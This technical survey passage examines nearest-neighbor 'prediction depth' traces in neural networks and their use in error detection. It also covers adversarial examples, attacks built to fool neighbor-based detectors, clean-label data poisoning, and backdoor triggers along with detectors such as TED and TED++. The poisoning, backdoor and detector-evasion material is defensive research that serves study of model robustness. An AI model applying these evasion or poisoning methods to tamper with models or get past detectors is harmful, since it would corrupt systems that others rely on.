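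To decide when to stop for each image, Kaya and colleagues used the first internal classifier whose top probability exceeded a threshold. For this VGG16, accuracy rose from 58.6 to at most 60.4 percent, although a perfect choice among the seven answers would have given 75 percent. The threshold fails on the images where stopping early matters most, because the correct answers that the network later replaces with wrong ones have an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers.

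*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) extends the idea to language models, testing them on prompts whose context can mislead them. On most datasets, and for a wide range of thresholds, stopping at an intermediate layer gave better answers than running the full model. These inputs were again selected for a known problem. The method also uses predictions from intermediate layers, so the results don't show whether a vote among neighbors would do as well.

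*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) describes an ideal stopping rule, which would stop at a classifier if its answer is correct or if no later classifier's would be. A real rule has to estimate this without knowing the true label or running the later classifiers. This is harder than judging whether the current answer is correct, since a wrong answer is worth revising only if a later one will be right.

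### Wrong labels in the training data

When a network memorizes wrong labels, the traces of the mislabeled training images change class from layer to layer. Baldock and colleagues randomized the labels of 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained five VGG16 networks on the same set of labels, each from a different random starting point. They measured how often the neighbor vote at each layer matched a mislabeled image's original label and how often it matched the new one.

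In the early layers, the vote tended to match the original label. In the later layers, it increasingly matched the new label. For example, a frog relabeled "ship" lies among other frogs in the early layers. Many of those frogs also have wrong labels, but the wrong labels are spread over several classes, so "frog" still wins the vote. By the late layers, the network has moved the image toward other training images labeled "ship", some of which are also relabeled.

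The same order appeared during training, when the networks first classified a relabeled frog as a frog and only later learned to classify it as a ship. This is one reason the researchers connect an image's depth with the time it takes to learn. But the curves are averages over thousands of images, so they don't show that each image changes class late in the network or that it does so only once.

The relabeled frog and the held-out ostrich have very similar traces, which start in the class the picture shows and end in another. The difference is that the network learned to output the frog's wrong label, whereas it misclassified the ostrich, whose recorded label is correct. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the image was in the training set and what label it had.

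Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, repeated the experiment with text. They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, including film review sentiment, news topics and hate speech detection. In each task they changed 15 percent of the training labels. They tracked how the representations of mislabeled texts moved between the classes, rather than counting neighbors. The movement was gradual, and the layers in which it happened depended on the task. Deeper layers mattered more for tasks on which the model generalized well.

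They also replaced or retrained layers to see which ones the memorized labels depended on. For most combinations of model and task, changing the most important single layer had less than 15 percent of the effect of changing all twelve. In two tasks they examined closely, they had to change 7 to 10 layers to undo the memorization completely. A late switch in image classifiers therefore doesn't imply a late switch in text classifiers, and the layer where the vote changes isn't necessarily where the wrong labels are stored.

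Neighbors can also help locate mislabeled training examples. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) examines models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When such a model misclassified a test example, looking at the nearest training examples often turned up wrong labels. A reviewer can therefore start with the neighbors of test errors, especially those that appear near several errors, instead of checking the whole training set. Some of these will be hubs, which are also neighbors of correct predictions, so it helps to compare how often each example appears near errors and near correct predictions.

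### Depth and softmax confidence as warning signs

The practical value of a trace depends on whether it predicts errors better than the network's own output does. The usual comparison is softmax confidence, the probability that the network gives to its top class. It requires no extra computation, but it is often too high for wrong answers.

Kaya and colleagues compared it with a score they call confusion, which measures how far the internal classifiers differ from the output. It is the sum

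Σ_i ‖F_final(x) − F_i(x)‖₁,

where F_i(x) is the list of class probabilities from the i-th internal classifier and F_final(x) is the list from the output. For example, if an internal classifier gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the output gives them 0.9 and 0.1, that classifier adds 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 to the score.

The VGG16 from the table made 4,135 errors. Compared with the average correct prediction, 228 of these errors (5.5 percent) had less confusion and 980 (24 percent) had higher softmax confidence. The comparison favors confusion, but it may exaggerate the difference because the average is not equally strict for both scores. If most correct predictions have a confidence near 1 and a few have a very low one, the average might lie below 70 percent of them, so flagging below-average confidence would flag only 30 percent of correct predictions. If confusion were spread evenly around its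 average, flagging above-average confusion would flag 50 percent. A score that flags more images will tend to miss fewer errors.

Papernot and McDaniel compared softmax confidence with credibility, their measure of neighbor support. On ordinary test images, softmax confidence tracked accuracy more closely, but almost all of its values were above 0.8, while the credibility of the more difficult house numbers ranged widely. Credibility is a p-value, so it need not equal the probability of a correct answer. With few ties, the calibration gives about 5 percent of ordinary images a credibility of 0.05 or less for their true label.

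They also gave the networks images from outside the task. When a network trained on handwritten digits received letters, its average softmax confidence was 33 percent and its average credibility was 6 percent. When a network trained on house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 52 and 15 percent. Credibility is lower in both cases, but the two scales differ, and 33 percent is also very low for softmax confidence, which is normally above 80. We would need to know how much each score's values for letters and digits overlap to say which score separates the two groups better.

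For language models, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tests whether wrong answers settle later than right ones. It uses a trained lens instead of neighbors to measure the depth at which an answer settles. Its results table gives 85 correlations between depth and being wrong, covering five models and 11 datasets, several in more than one version. Of these, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and the highest is 0.48. (The percentages in the paper's text, 97 percent positive and 80 percent below 0.3, don't match the table.) A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of the variation, too little to identify individual errors.

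On average, the probability of the final answer also rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, though it ended lower for wrong ones. In two of the five models, the difference in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did better. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that more capable models may handle uncertain questions differently, but the larger models in the study showed no significant trend.

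*RAT* (2025) is less direct evidence. It scores predictions by input margin, which is how much an input can change before the prediction does, and reports that this is competitive with other ways of detecting errors on several benchmarks. Depth correlates with input margin at about −0.7 in one VGG16 experiment, but this doesn't establish that depth would detect errors too. The correlation leaves about half of the variation in margin unexplained, and that half could be what identifies the errors.

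None of these studies compares k-NN prediction depth with softmax confidence on the same predictions. A fair test would set a threshold for each so that both flag the same share of correct predictions, say 10 percent, and then count the errors each one catches. It should also check whether the two together catch more errors than softmax confidence alone. Depth and output margin are strongly related, so the output may already contain much of the information that depth provides.

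### Rare subgroups, corrupted images and data cleaning

Rare but valid images can have the same trace as damaged ones, so people who clean datasets can't rely on a high prediction depth alone to find bad examples automatically.

Suppose the reference set contains 12 ostriches, and a layer places a new ostrich next to all of them. The other 18 of its 30 neighbors might be deer, horses and another bird. A photograph so blurred that it shows only a brown patch on a green background has no features distinctive of any one class, so its neighbors are brown things on green backgrounds. Both images could easily end up with neighbors labeled as 13 birds, 9 deer and 8 horses, and the trace doesn't record why those neighbors are close.

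Baldock and colleagues point out that this matters for fairness as well as accuracy. A network needs examples of rare subgroups in its training set to handle such cases, and a filter that removes ambiguous images will tend to remove those examples. The resulting errors may not be noticeable in overall accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 birds, and if 10 of them were ostriches, misclassifying all 10 would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

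Unusual elements in an otherwise clear picture can delay agreement too. Meng and colleagues looked at images whose neighbor labels settled only in the late layers, even though people found the images easy and the training data had plenty of similar examples. Many of these images had cluttered backgrounds or contained text. Some were airplanes that the network misclassified. Judging from their neighbors, the network seemed to have treated a contrail as a bird's neck or leg, or as a branch with a bird on it. Deleting such airplanes from a training set would remove the examples from which a network could learn that contrails go with airplanes.

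It is safer to use depth to decide which images a person should look at first. The reviewer can then look at each image's neighbors. If the nearest birds to a doubtful bird are other ostriches, it probably belongs to a small but real group. A blurred picture will have little in common with its nearest birds except color. When the subgroups are known, one should also compare their removal rates. A filter that removes 2 percent of all birds but 60 percent of the ostriches removes most of a subgroup, whatever its effect on the average.

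Automatic relabeling is even riskier. We would expect an early, steady vote for another class from a mislabeled image, but also from a correctly labeled bird in a blue sky. A program that changed every such label to match the neighbors would correct the real mistakes, but it would also relabel the flying birds as airplanes. The next network trained on those labels would then learn to classify birds against a blue sky as airplanes.

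## What deliberately altered inputs look like

Adversarial examples tend to have neighbors from their original class in the early layers and from the wrong class in the later ones. But someone who knows about the neighbor search can alter an image so that its neighbors look normal in most layers.

These images make a good test because, unlike natural errors such as the truck without a cab, each has an unaltered copy. We know the image's original class and that the alteration caused the error, and we can compare the traces of the two versions layer by layer.

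### Mixed labels in the lower layers

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel compared clean and altered photographs of traffic signs from 43 classes. At each layer, they counted the distinct labels among an image's 75 nearest training images. The count fell toward the output for both clean and altered images, but in the lower layers it was higher for the altered ones. Altered images also had fewer neighbors whose labels matched the network's final prediction.

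The researchers concluded that the alteration creates an ambiguity in the lower layers, which later leads to the mistake. The counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. Mixed labels also don't necessarily indicate tampering, because unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird have mixed neighbors too.

### Recovering the original class

If an altered image's neighbors in the early layers still come from the original class, a vote over all the layers can sometimes give the right answer when the network doesn't. Papernot and McDaniel tested this with three standard ways of altering images. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in one step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a very small change that still makes the network misclassify the image. The table shows the percentage of altered images classified correctly, first by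 the network alone and then by the neighbor vote.

| Images | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 27.1 → 54.9 | 0.7 → 16.8 | 0.7 → 94.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.3 → 28.6 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 4.7 → 80.5 |
| Traffic signs | 12.3 → 22.3 | 6.5 → 13.6 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

The neighbors' vote improves accuracy in all nine cases, but by very different amounts. On MNIST, the network's accuracy is equally low under the iterative and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but the vote recovers nearly all of the correct answers under Carlini-Wagner and only about a sixth under the iterative attack.

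A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone alters a 6 so that the network calls it a 5, and we look up 75 neighbors at each of four layers. If 75, 60, 20 and 0 of the neighbors are sixes and the rest are fives, the sixes win by 155 to 145. If a different alteration leaves 60, 20, 0 and 0 sixes, the fives win by 220 to 80. Both times, the network outputs 5 and all the neighbors at the last layer are fives, but the vote differs because the neighbors change to fives earlier in the second case.

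Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the iterative attack gives the image some real features of the wrong class. This would also explain why images altered this way often fool other networks. The Carlini-Wagner images had especially few neighbors that matched the wrong prediction, so the researchers suggest using the number of matching neighbors to measure an attack's strength.

They also compared the network's softmax confidence with credibility, a p-value that measures how well the neighbors support an answer. For traffic signs altered by the first two methods, softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9, while credibility was below 0.5 for most altered images. A credibility below 0.5 isn't suspicious alone, because the calibration allows up to about half of all ordinary images to fall below that value. But the two scores clearly differed, and when credibility was high, the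 vote had often recovered the original class.

### Alterations made with the search in mind

None of those three methods takes the neighbor search into account. Papernot and McDaniel therefore also altered images specifically to mislead the search, concentrating on the first layer it covers. They succeeded on 19.6 percent of the MNIST digits and 70.0 percent of the house numbers, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 for the digits and 0.1 for the house numbers on a scale from 0 to 1.

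They argued that these alterations succeeded because they changed what the pictures showed. In their examples, the altered images are either ambiguous or show the digit that the vote predicts. If a 4 has turned into a 9, calling it a 9 is hardly a mistake. They took this as evidence that a limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of a harmless alteration.

The argument is reasonable for those images, but it doesn't show that every successful alteration has to change the meaning. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the method for MNIST, again with k = 75, and tested it against a stronger attack. The neighbor vote classified 98.83 percent of the clean digits correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2, its accuracy fell to 17.44 percent under the stronger attack, compared with 88.91 percent under the earlier kind of alteration,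 so the original test had made the method look much safer than it was. With a limit of 0.3, the stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero.

When Sitawarin and Wagner limited the change to each pixel, the changes were usually spread over the whole image and did not noticeably alter its meaning. They also tried penalizing the total size of the change instead, which again brought accuracy to zero but sometimes did alter the meaning. In one image, a faint gap in a line made a 6 look somewhat like a 5.

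In one example, the five nearest neighbors of a clean image of a 6 are all sixes at each of the four layers. Each successfully altered version has mostly fives as neighbors from the second layer on, but its first-layer neighbors are generally still sixes. The trace is therefore not completely normal, because the neighbors of MNIST digits usually match the prediction from the first layer.

That clue would help little on CIFAR-10, where even unaltered images often have neighbors in early layers with labels that differ from the prediction. An attacker can also target the first layer, as Papernot and McDaniel did with some success.

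### Detectors that learn the usual label counts

Nonconformity counts every neighbor with a different label equally. But if images classified as trucks usually have a few ships among their neighbors at some layer, a few ships are no cause for concern, while a few frogs might be. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, 2020) built a detector that learns the usual proportions of neighbor labels from clean images that the network did not train on.

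For each layer and class, it compares an input's label counts n(c) with the counts expected for that class:

T = Σ n(c) ln( n(c) / (k · π(c)) ),

where π(c) is the usual share of label c, and a label with no neighbors adds nothing. T is zero when the counts match the usual shares exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

Suppose the network calls an image a dog, and its ten nearest neighbors at some layer are 6 cats, 3 dogs and 1 fox. If images classified as dogs average 2 cats, 7 dogs and 1 fox at that layer, T for "dog" is 4.05. If real cat images average 6.5 cats, 2.5 dogs and 1 fox, T for "cat" is 0.07. The image is unusual for a dog but typical for a cat, as we would expect if someone had altered a cat picture.

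The detector turns each T into a p-value and combines the p-values over the layers into one value q for each class. Its final score is

log( largest q among the other classes / q of the predicted class ).

If q is 0.6 for cat and 0.01 for dog, the score is 4.1 with natural logarithms. Raghuram and colleagues expect correctly classified images to have low scores and adversarial examples to have high ones. Natural errors should fall in between, because they can be typical of both their true class and the images the network usually puts in the predicted class.

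They compared two versions of their detector with five others on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, and theirs did best in almost all cases. Papernot and McDaniel's method worked well on some alterations and failed on others, which fits the uneven recovery rates in the table. Unlike two of the other five, the new detector doesn't need altered images for training, so its user doesn't have to guess what kind of alteration to expect.

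Raghuram and colleagues also tested the detector against alterations designed to mislead a neighbor search. It usually still did better than the other methods, though one of them beat it on house numbers by the main measure. The test assumed an attacker who knew everything about the network but only part of the detector, and the alterations targeted the total neighbor counts rather than the detector's own score. An attacker who knew that score might do better. The history of Papernot and McDaniel's method is a good reason to wait for other researchers to try such attacks.

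### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also be able to tamper with the training data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds a few slightly altered images with correct labels, so that the trained network misclassifies one particular image. People who check the labels will find nothing wrong. For example, the added images may look like frogs and carry the label "frog", but the network represents them as if they were airplanes.

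A mismatch between an altered training image's label and its neighbors' labels can reveal the alteration. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed every training image whose label was not the most common one among its k nearest neighbors. They used only the last hidden layer, so their method checks one row of the trace.

| Type of poisoning | Check | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
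|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Neighbor labels, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance from the class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | Neighbor labels, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from the class average | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

After the neighbor check, none of the attacks worked, but losing 4.3 percent of the good images is a real drawback. Those training sets had 500 images each, so the check discarded about 21 good images to remove 5 poisoned ones. The discarded good images probably included unusual members of their class, such as birds that resemble airplanes.

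A k of 50 is large for a training set of 500 images, and a k of 5,000 is far larger than in most studies of traces. A few poisoned images may lie close together and count toward one another's labels, so k has to be large enough for clean images to outnumber them. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. The check became less reliable when the class surrounding the poisoned images had less than about 70 percent as many examples as the others. Repeating that class's images until the classes were equal in size fixed this.

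The check depends on the poisoned images lying among images of another class, and Peri and colleagues warn that it may work less well when they don't. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that the neighbor check stopped the tested attacks after removing 26 images, compared with 50 for a distance-based check, but describes both checks as vulnerable to an attacker who plans for them.

### Backdoors and very small reference sets

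Another kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain mark, called a trigger. The network works normally on inputs without the trigger. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) compares inputs with the average representation of the chosen class. In the second half of the network, clean images of that class move toward the average earlier than images with the trigger. The later movement of images with the trigger resembles a high prediction depth, although the method doesn't use neighbor labels.

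A detector called Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) uses the labels of nearby images at each layer to identify altered inputs. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean labeled images by their distance from the input and records the position of the first one with the predicted label. If the prediction is "ship" and the three nearest images are a frog, a bird and a ship, in that order, the position is 3. This works even with five reference images per class, too few for a vote of 30 neighbors to make much sense. TED then checks whether the sequence of positions across layers resembles those of clean images.

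The reference images have to be clean. If they come from a poisoned training set, the nearest neighbors of an input with the trigger could be other images with the same trigger and the false label. The neighbors' labels would then match the attacker's answer at every layer where the trigger affects the distances.

Even with clean references, TED can miss altered inputs because it ignores how far away the neighbors are. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, found layers at which most images with a trigger lay well outside the region of the clean images, yet had an image of the attacker's class as their nearest neighbor. As with the misclassified handwritten 9, only the distances were unusual. Their version assigns the worst possible position when the nearest image of the predicted class is farther away than is normal for that class.

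Both detectors were tested on a ResNet18 with nine kinds of backdoor. The table gives the average results on CIFAR-10 as AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen image with a trigger as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Clean images per class | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
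| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Taking distance into account helps most when there are few reference images, but with five images per class the older version was still better against two of the nine backdoors. On Tiny ImageNet, with its 200 classes, TED++ averaged 0.89 over four backdoors. A detector that doesn't use neighbors beat it on three of them but did worse than guessing on the fourth.

Two of the nine backdoors were already known for defeating detectors that look for unusual representations, but they predate TED++, so nobody designed them to defeat it. *TED-LaST* (2025) is another revision of TED, intended to defend against attackers who adapt to the detector.

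### What a normal trace rules out

A normal trace is evidence against tampering, but only weak evidence if the attacker knew about the neighbor search. Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every digit with a credibility below 0.1, which lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.83 to 91.15 percent, counting rejected digits as errors. Even so, 28 percent of the successfully altered images passed with a pixel limit of 0.2, and 43 percent passed with a limit of 0.3.

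About 92 percent of clean images pass the check. If 1 in 100 inputs is such an altered image, then among the inputs that pass, about 1 in 330 is altered at the lower limit and 1 in 210 at the higher one, so the check reduces the risk of accepting an altered image by a factor of two or three. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't try to raise the altered images' credibility, so an attacker who did might get more of them through. The two still consider credibility a more robust warning sign than softmax confidence.

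The calibration limits how often ordinary images look unusual, but it can't limit how often altered images look normal, because an attacker can choose ones that do.

A normal trace is therefore some evidence against alterations like the Carlini-Wagner ones, which leave many early neighbors in the original class. It can't rule out an alteration designed to fool the neighbor search, a backdoor whose triggered images are also in the reference set, or a natural error where the neighbors match the wrong label from the first layer.

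## Whether the layer of agreement is where the decision is made

Suppose that most of an image's neighbors are cats from layer 4 on, and that the network's answer is "cat". This doesn't show that the network decided at layer 4 and that the later layers only passed the answer along. The problem with that inference is easiest to see when the neighbors agree from the start.

If the vote matches the prediction at the raw pixels and at every layer after that, the prediction depth is 0. Baldock and colleagues report that this is true of the large majority of Fashion MNIST images. If prediction depth showed where the decision is made, the network would have decided on these images before any of its layers had run. An untrained copy of the network would receive the same pixels and so have the same neighbors at the input, although its answers would be little better than guesses. The vote at the input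 therefore reflects only the dataset, in which images with similar pixels tend to have the same label. The vote at layer 4 reflects both this and what the first four layers did, and the trace doesn't separate the two.

### The argument that some layer must have moved the input

Papernot and McDaniel argued in 2018 that when a network misclassifies an input, one of its layers must have transformed a representation that was "by definition in the correct class initially". The input does belong to its true class by definition, but its nearest neighbors in input space need not belong to that class.

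The birds in a blue sky, for example, had airplanes as neighbors from the start, so no layer moved them away from the other birds. If anything went wrong inside the network, it was that no layer moved them closer.

"In the correct class" could instead mean that the remaining layers would turn a representation into the correct answer. Let R_λ(c) be the set of representations at layer λ that the remaining layers turn into the answer c. If the network classifies an image of a cat as a dog, the image's pixels are in R_0(dog), its representation after one layer is in R_1(dog), and so on. By this definition, the image is in the wrong class at every layer, including the input.

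The argument therefore works only for errors whose neighbors start out in the correct class and end up in the wrong one. These include the ostriches and many adversarial examples. Even then, the layer where the vote changes may not have caused the error. Papernot and McDaniel describe small alterations as growing gradually from layer to layer. Suppose an alteration starts at size 1, each layer doubles it, and the vote changes once the size passes 100. The size is 64 after layer 6 and 128 after layer 7, so the vote changes at layer 7, even though layer 7 doubles the alteration just as every other layer does.

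### Why a layer can't add information about the input

A layer with fixed weights always turns the same representation into the same output. It can lose information about the input, as a ReLU does, but it can't add any. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much a representation h reduces our uncertainty about the label Y,

I(h_{λ+1}; Y) ≤ I(h_λ; Y).

If an image's neighbors first agree at layer 4, whatever distinguishes its class was already present at layer 3 and in the pixels. The weights contain knowledge from training, but they are the same for every image.

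Agreement can appear without new information. In a small example, two numbers describe each image, its brightness and a class signal that is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. One cat is at (50, 0), a dog is at (50.1, 1) and another cat is at (52, 0). The dog is about 1 away from the first cat and the other cat is 2 away, so the first cat's nearest neighbor is the dog. If a layer then multiplies the second number by 1,000, the dog is about 1,000 away and the other cat is still 2 away, so the nearest neighbor is now the other cat. The layer added no information, because dividing the second number by 1,000 would undo it. A probe that used only the second number would classify every image correctly both before and after the layer.

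What increased is the amount of information that a neighbor vote can use. Murali and colleagues work with a measure of this kind, called usable information, which depends on what the reader of a representation is able to compute. For one input, it is

log₂ p(correct label, given the input) − log₂ p(correct label, given nothing),

where each p is the probability assigned by the best available reader of the permitted type. With ten equally common classes, a reader that sees nothing gives the correct label a probability of 0.1. If seeing the input raises this to 0.8, the usable information is 3 bits. If the probability stays at 0.1, it is zero, even if a more capable reader could identify the class perfectly. Usable information can therefore rise from one layer to the next while mutual information stays the same or falls.

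### A different probe gives a different layer

In Baldock and colleagues' VGG16, logistic regression could separate the CIFAR-10 training images after the first convolution, at an earlier layer than a neighbor vote could. If a probe's success showed where the network makes its decision, the network would have decided about the same images at two different layers.

Separating the training images is also weak evidence, so the earlier layer is not a better answer to where the decision is made. After the first convolution, the network represents each image with 65,536 numbers, and there are only 50,000 images. With more numbers than images, flat boundaries can generally separate the images under any labels, even random ones.

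This explanation assumes that the probe comes after the ReLU. A convolution without a ReLU only multiplies, adds and shifts, so a flat boundary in its output corresponds to a flat boundary in the pixels. A logistic regression placed before the ReLU could therefore separate only images that it could already separate from their pixels. Separating 50,000 images using 3,072 pixel values per image would be surprising, but if it happened, the first convolution would have contributed nothing to the separation.

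Baldock and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe on a random half of the images and tested it on the other half. A probe can't do well on this test just by memorizing, so the test is a better measure of what can be read from the representation. But it still doesn't show that the network uses the boundary the probe found, because the probe fits its own weights, which differ from those of the network's next layer.

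### Class information that is there but not clustered

A network can also classify inputs well when most of their nearest neighbors have the wrong label. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed in Task-Induced Implicit Neural Representation Weight*, studied an image classifier that never receives pixels. For each photograph, a small network learns to produce the right color at each position, so its weights encode the picture. A ten-block transformer, which they call the reader, takes these weights as input and predicts the class.

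The small networks all start from the same weights and take only a few learning steps, and the reader's errors also influence how these networks are trained. Guo and colleagues' clustered hypothesis is that training for classification makes weights cluster by class. If it were true, one would expect to see such clusters in these networks. Under their alternative, the routed hypothesis, the weights contain information about the class but don't form simple clusters, and the reader has to combine the right parts of the weights.

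The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a set of photographs with ten classes, averaged over four versions of the system with three random starting points each.

| What the probe reads | Five nearest neighbors | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, compressed to 128 numbers | 17.7 | 40.2 |
| The reader's first internal representation | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| A late block of the reader | 56.7 | 64.1 |

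The reader reaches 62.0 percent accuracy from an input where the neighbor vote does only slightly better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Weak agreement at a layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer contains no information later layers can use.

Between the first two rows, the neighbor vote improves while logistic regression gets worse. So the choice of probe can change whether a step seems to help, as well as when the class seems to become readable. In a related comparison on the compressed weights, assigning each image to the class with the nearest average was right 41 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the neighbor vote. Both methods use distances, so distance itself isn't the problem. Averaging cancels out much of the variation that makes single neighbors misleading.

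Guo and colleagues then compared 19 versions of the system. Neighbor agreement in the weights ranged from 21 to 29 percent and had a correlation of −0.34 with the reader's accuracy. Late in the reader, agreement ranged from 52 to 56 percent and the correlation was 0.94. The rank correlation there was only 0.65, so a few versions with low accuracy may account for much of the 0.94.

They also tried to force the weights to cluster by class. On average, the four versions trained this way had slightly higher neighbor agreement in the weights than twelve others (25.7 against 23.8 percent), but lower reader accuracy (59.2 against 61.7 percent). The effect on agreement is uncertain, because one of the four versions had 29.5 percent and another 21.3. In a smaller comparison with three starting points per version, the gain in agreement disappeared but the loss of accuracy remained. These results give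 little reason to think better clustering at the input would help the reader, though they don't establish that it does harm.

To find out what the reader uses, Guo and colleagues changed its input. Each unit of a small network has several weights and one bias, a constant that the unit adds to its result. Neutralizing the biases lowered the accuracy of five readers by 17.0 points on average, while neutralizing a comparable weight lowered it by 0.2 points. Giving each image the biases from another image lowered it by 17.8 points.

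A neighbor vote on the biases alone was right for 29 percent of the images, compared with 22 percent for the other weights. The probe suggested that the biases were informative, but it couldn't have shown how much the reader depended on them. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one kind of classifier, which has an unusual input. How often ordinary image classifiers rely on information that a neighbor vote misses remains to be measured.

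### Interventions and controls

Replacing an image's whole representation at layer 4 with another image's cannot show whether the decision is made there. In a plain chain of layers, everything after layer 4 depends only on what layer 4 produces, so a cat image given a dog image's representation will always get the dog image's output. The same would happen at layer 1 or layer 12.

The replacement has to be partial. One could move the cat's representation toward those of dogs until most of its neighbors are dogs, then compare the effect with that of an equally large move in a random direction. Shuffling the biases is a partial replacement of this kind. The altered representation should also be about as close to its neighbors as real ones are to theirs, because the later layers may behave unpredictably on a representation that no real image would produce.

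The table lists this test with four others.

| Test | Would support a decision at layer 4 | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the representation at layer 4 until the vote changes | The output changes too, and random moves of the same size rarely change it | The output stays the same, or random moves change it just as often |
| Bypass some of the later layers | The answer survives more often than for images that settle late | The answer changes just as often as for those images |
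| Compute the trace in an untrained network | The neighbors don't agree by layer 4 | The neighbors agree just as early |
| Train a network on shuffled labels | Neighbors at layer 4 no longer share the original class | They still share it |
| Repeat with other random starting points | The depth and the effects of the interventions stay similar | They vary, although the accuracy doesn't |

Bypassing layers is easy to get wrong. Taking the neighbor vote at layer 4 as the answer doesn't test whether the later layers matter for an image with a prediction depth of 4, because the vote equals the network's prediction by definition. In a ResNet, one can instead switch off a later block and leave only its skip connection. If the answer then changes, the cause may simply be that the final layer was trained on representations that had passed through every block, so the result needs to be compared with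 the result for late-settling images.

Baldock and colleagues write that they would not expect a network to generalize well if its later layers were frozen. Adversarial examples also suggest that the later layers matter to the decision, since an image and its altered copy can have much the same neighbor labels in the early layers and still get different answers.

An untrained network shows how much agreement comes from the pixels and the architecture alone. Baldock and colleagues used one as a baseline in their hinge-loss experiment. They compared average accuracy for two classes, so their result doesn't show which individual images would settle early without training. To find out, one would compute the neighbor votes in the untrained network and compare them with the trained network's predictions, since the untrained network's own predictions mean nothing.

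The frogs relabeled "ship" are more direct evidence. Their neighbors in the early layers still tend to be frogs. Early agreement on "frog" for a correctly labeled frog may therefore come from visual similarity that would appear in those layers whatever label the network had to learn.

Few experiments compare evidence from representations with evidence from interventions. Dankers and Titov did so with mislabeled texts, and neither kind of evidence pointed to a single layer.

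Repeating an experiment with different starting points tests whether a result is stable, but a stable result can still be irrelevant to the decision. For example, the vote at the raw pixels is identical in every network, so we can't learn from it how any of them decides.

### Shortcuts and low prediction depth

The best argument for interpreting prediction depth causally comes from research on shortcuts. Murali and colleagues argue that a shortcut is harmful when it is easier for the network than the genuine features, and that prediction depth can measure this.

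The researchers tested the idea with pairs of pictures, one above the other. In training, both pictures predicted the label. They then blanked out the top picture, which served as the shortcut, to see whether a ResNet18 could still classify the bottom one. Random guessing would be right half the time. KMNIST is a collection of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Bottom picture (mean depth) | Top picture (mean depth) | Accuracy without the top picture |
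|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (3.9) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Fashion MNIST (3.9) | MNIST (2.2) | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (5.0) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 98.3% |
| KMNIST (5.0) | MNIST (2.2) | 50.5% |
| MNIST (2.2) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 99.5% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

The network learned the genuine feature when the shortcut had the greater depth, and relied almost completely on the shortcut in two of the three cases where the shortcut had the lower depth. In the last row, the two depths are close, and the accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points over four training runs. All four runs had almost perfect accuracy with both pictures present, so the random starting point affected how much the network relied on the patch, but ordinary accuracy did not show this difference.

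Another experiment used KMNIST characters with an added white patch whose position revealed the class. A VGG16 trained on these images had a mean depth of 1.06, compared with 5.25 for one trained on the original characters. On characters without the patch, the first network was right about 8 percent of the time and the second about 98 percent.

Removing the patch shows that the network depends on it. The heat maps that Murali and colleagues made for layer 1 also highlight the patch, but they are weaker evidence. To make a map for an inner layer, the researchers attached a smoothed neighbor vote to that layer and looked for the parts of the image that affected the vote. The network's own answer could depend on something else.

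More realistic data gave similar results. Two DenseNets learned to detect COVID-19 and pneumonia from X-rays, but most of the sick patients came from different collections than the healthy ones. Many images settled in the first four layers, although both tasks are hard even for people. The heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs.

For collapsed lungs, the shortcut was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The mean depth was 53.43 when all the sick patients had a drain and 75.33 when none did. The model ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 94 percent of the time when the sick patient had a drain and 74 percent when not. Patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, so editing the drain out of an X-ray would be a cleaner test.

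Changing the training data provides a control. In one set of training photographs, 90 percent of the cows stood on grass and 90 percent of the birds were on water. A ResNet18 trained on them reached 59.9 percent accuracy when the backgrounds were reversed, and many images settled at layer 1. When the training photographs had equal numbers of each animal on each background, images tended to settle at later layers and accuracy rose to 80.2 percent.

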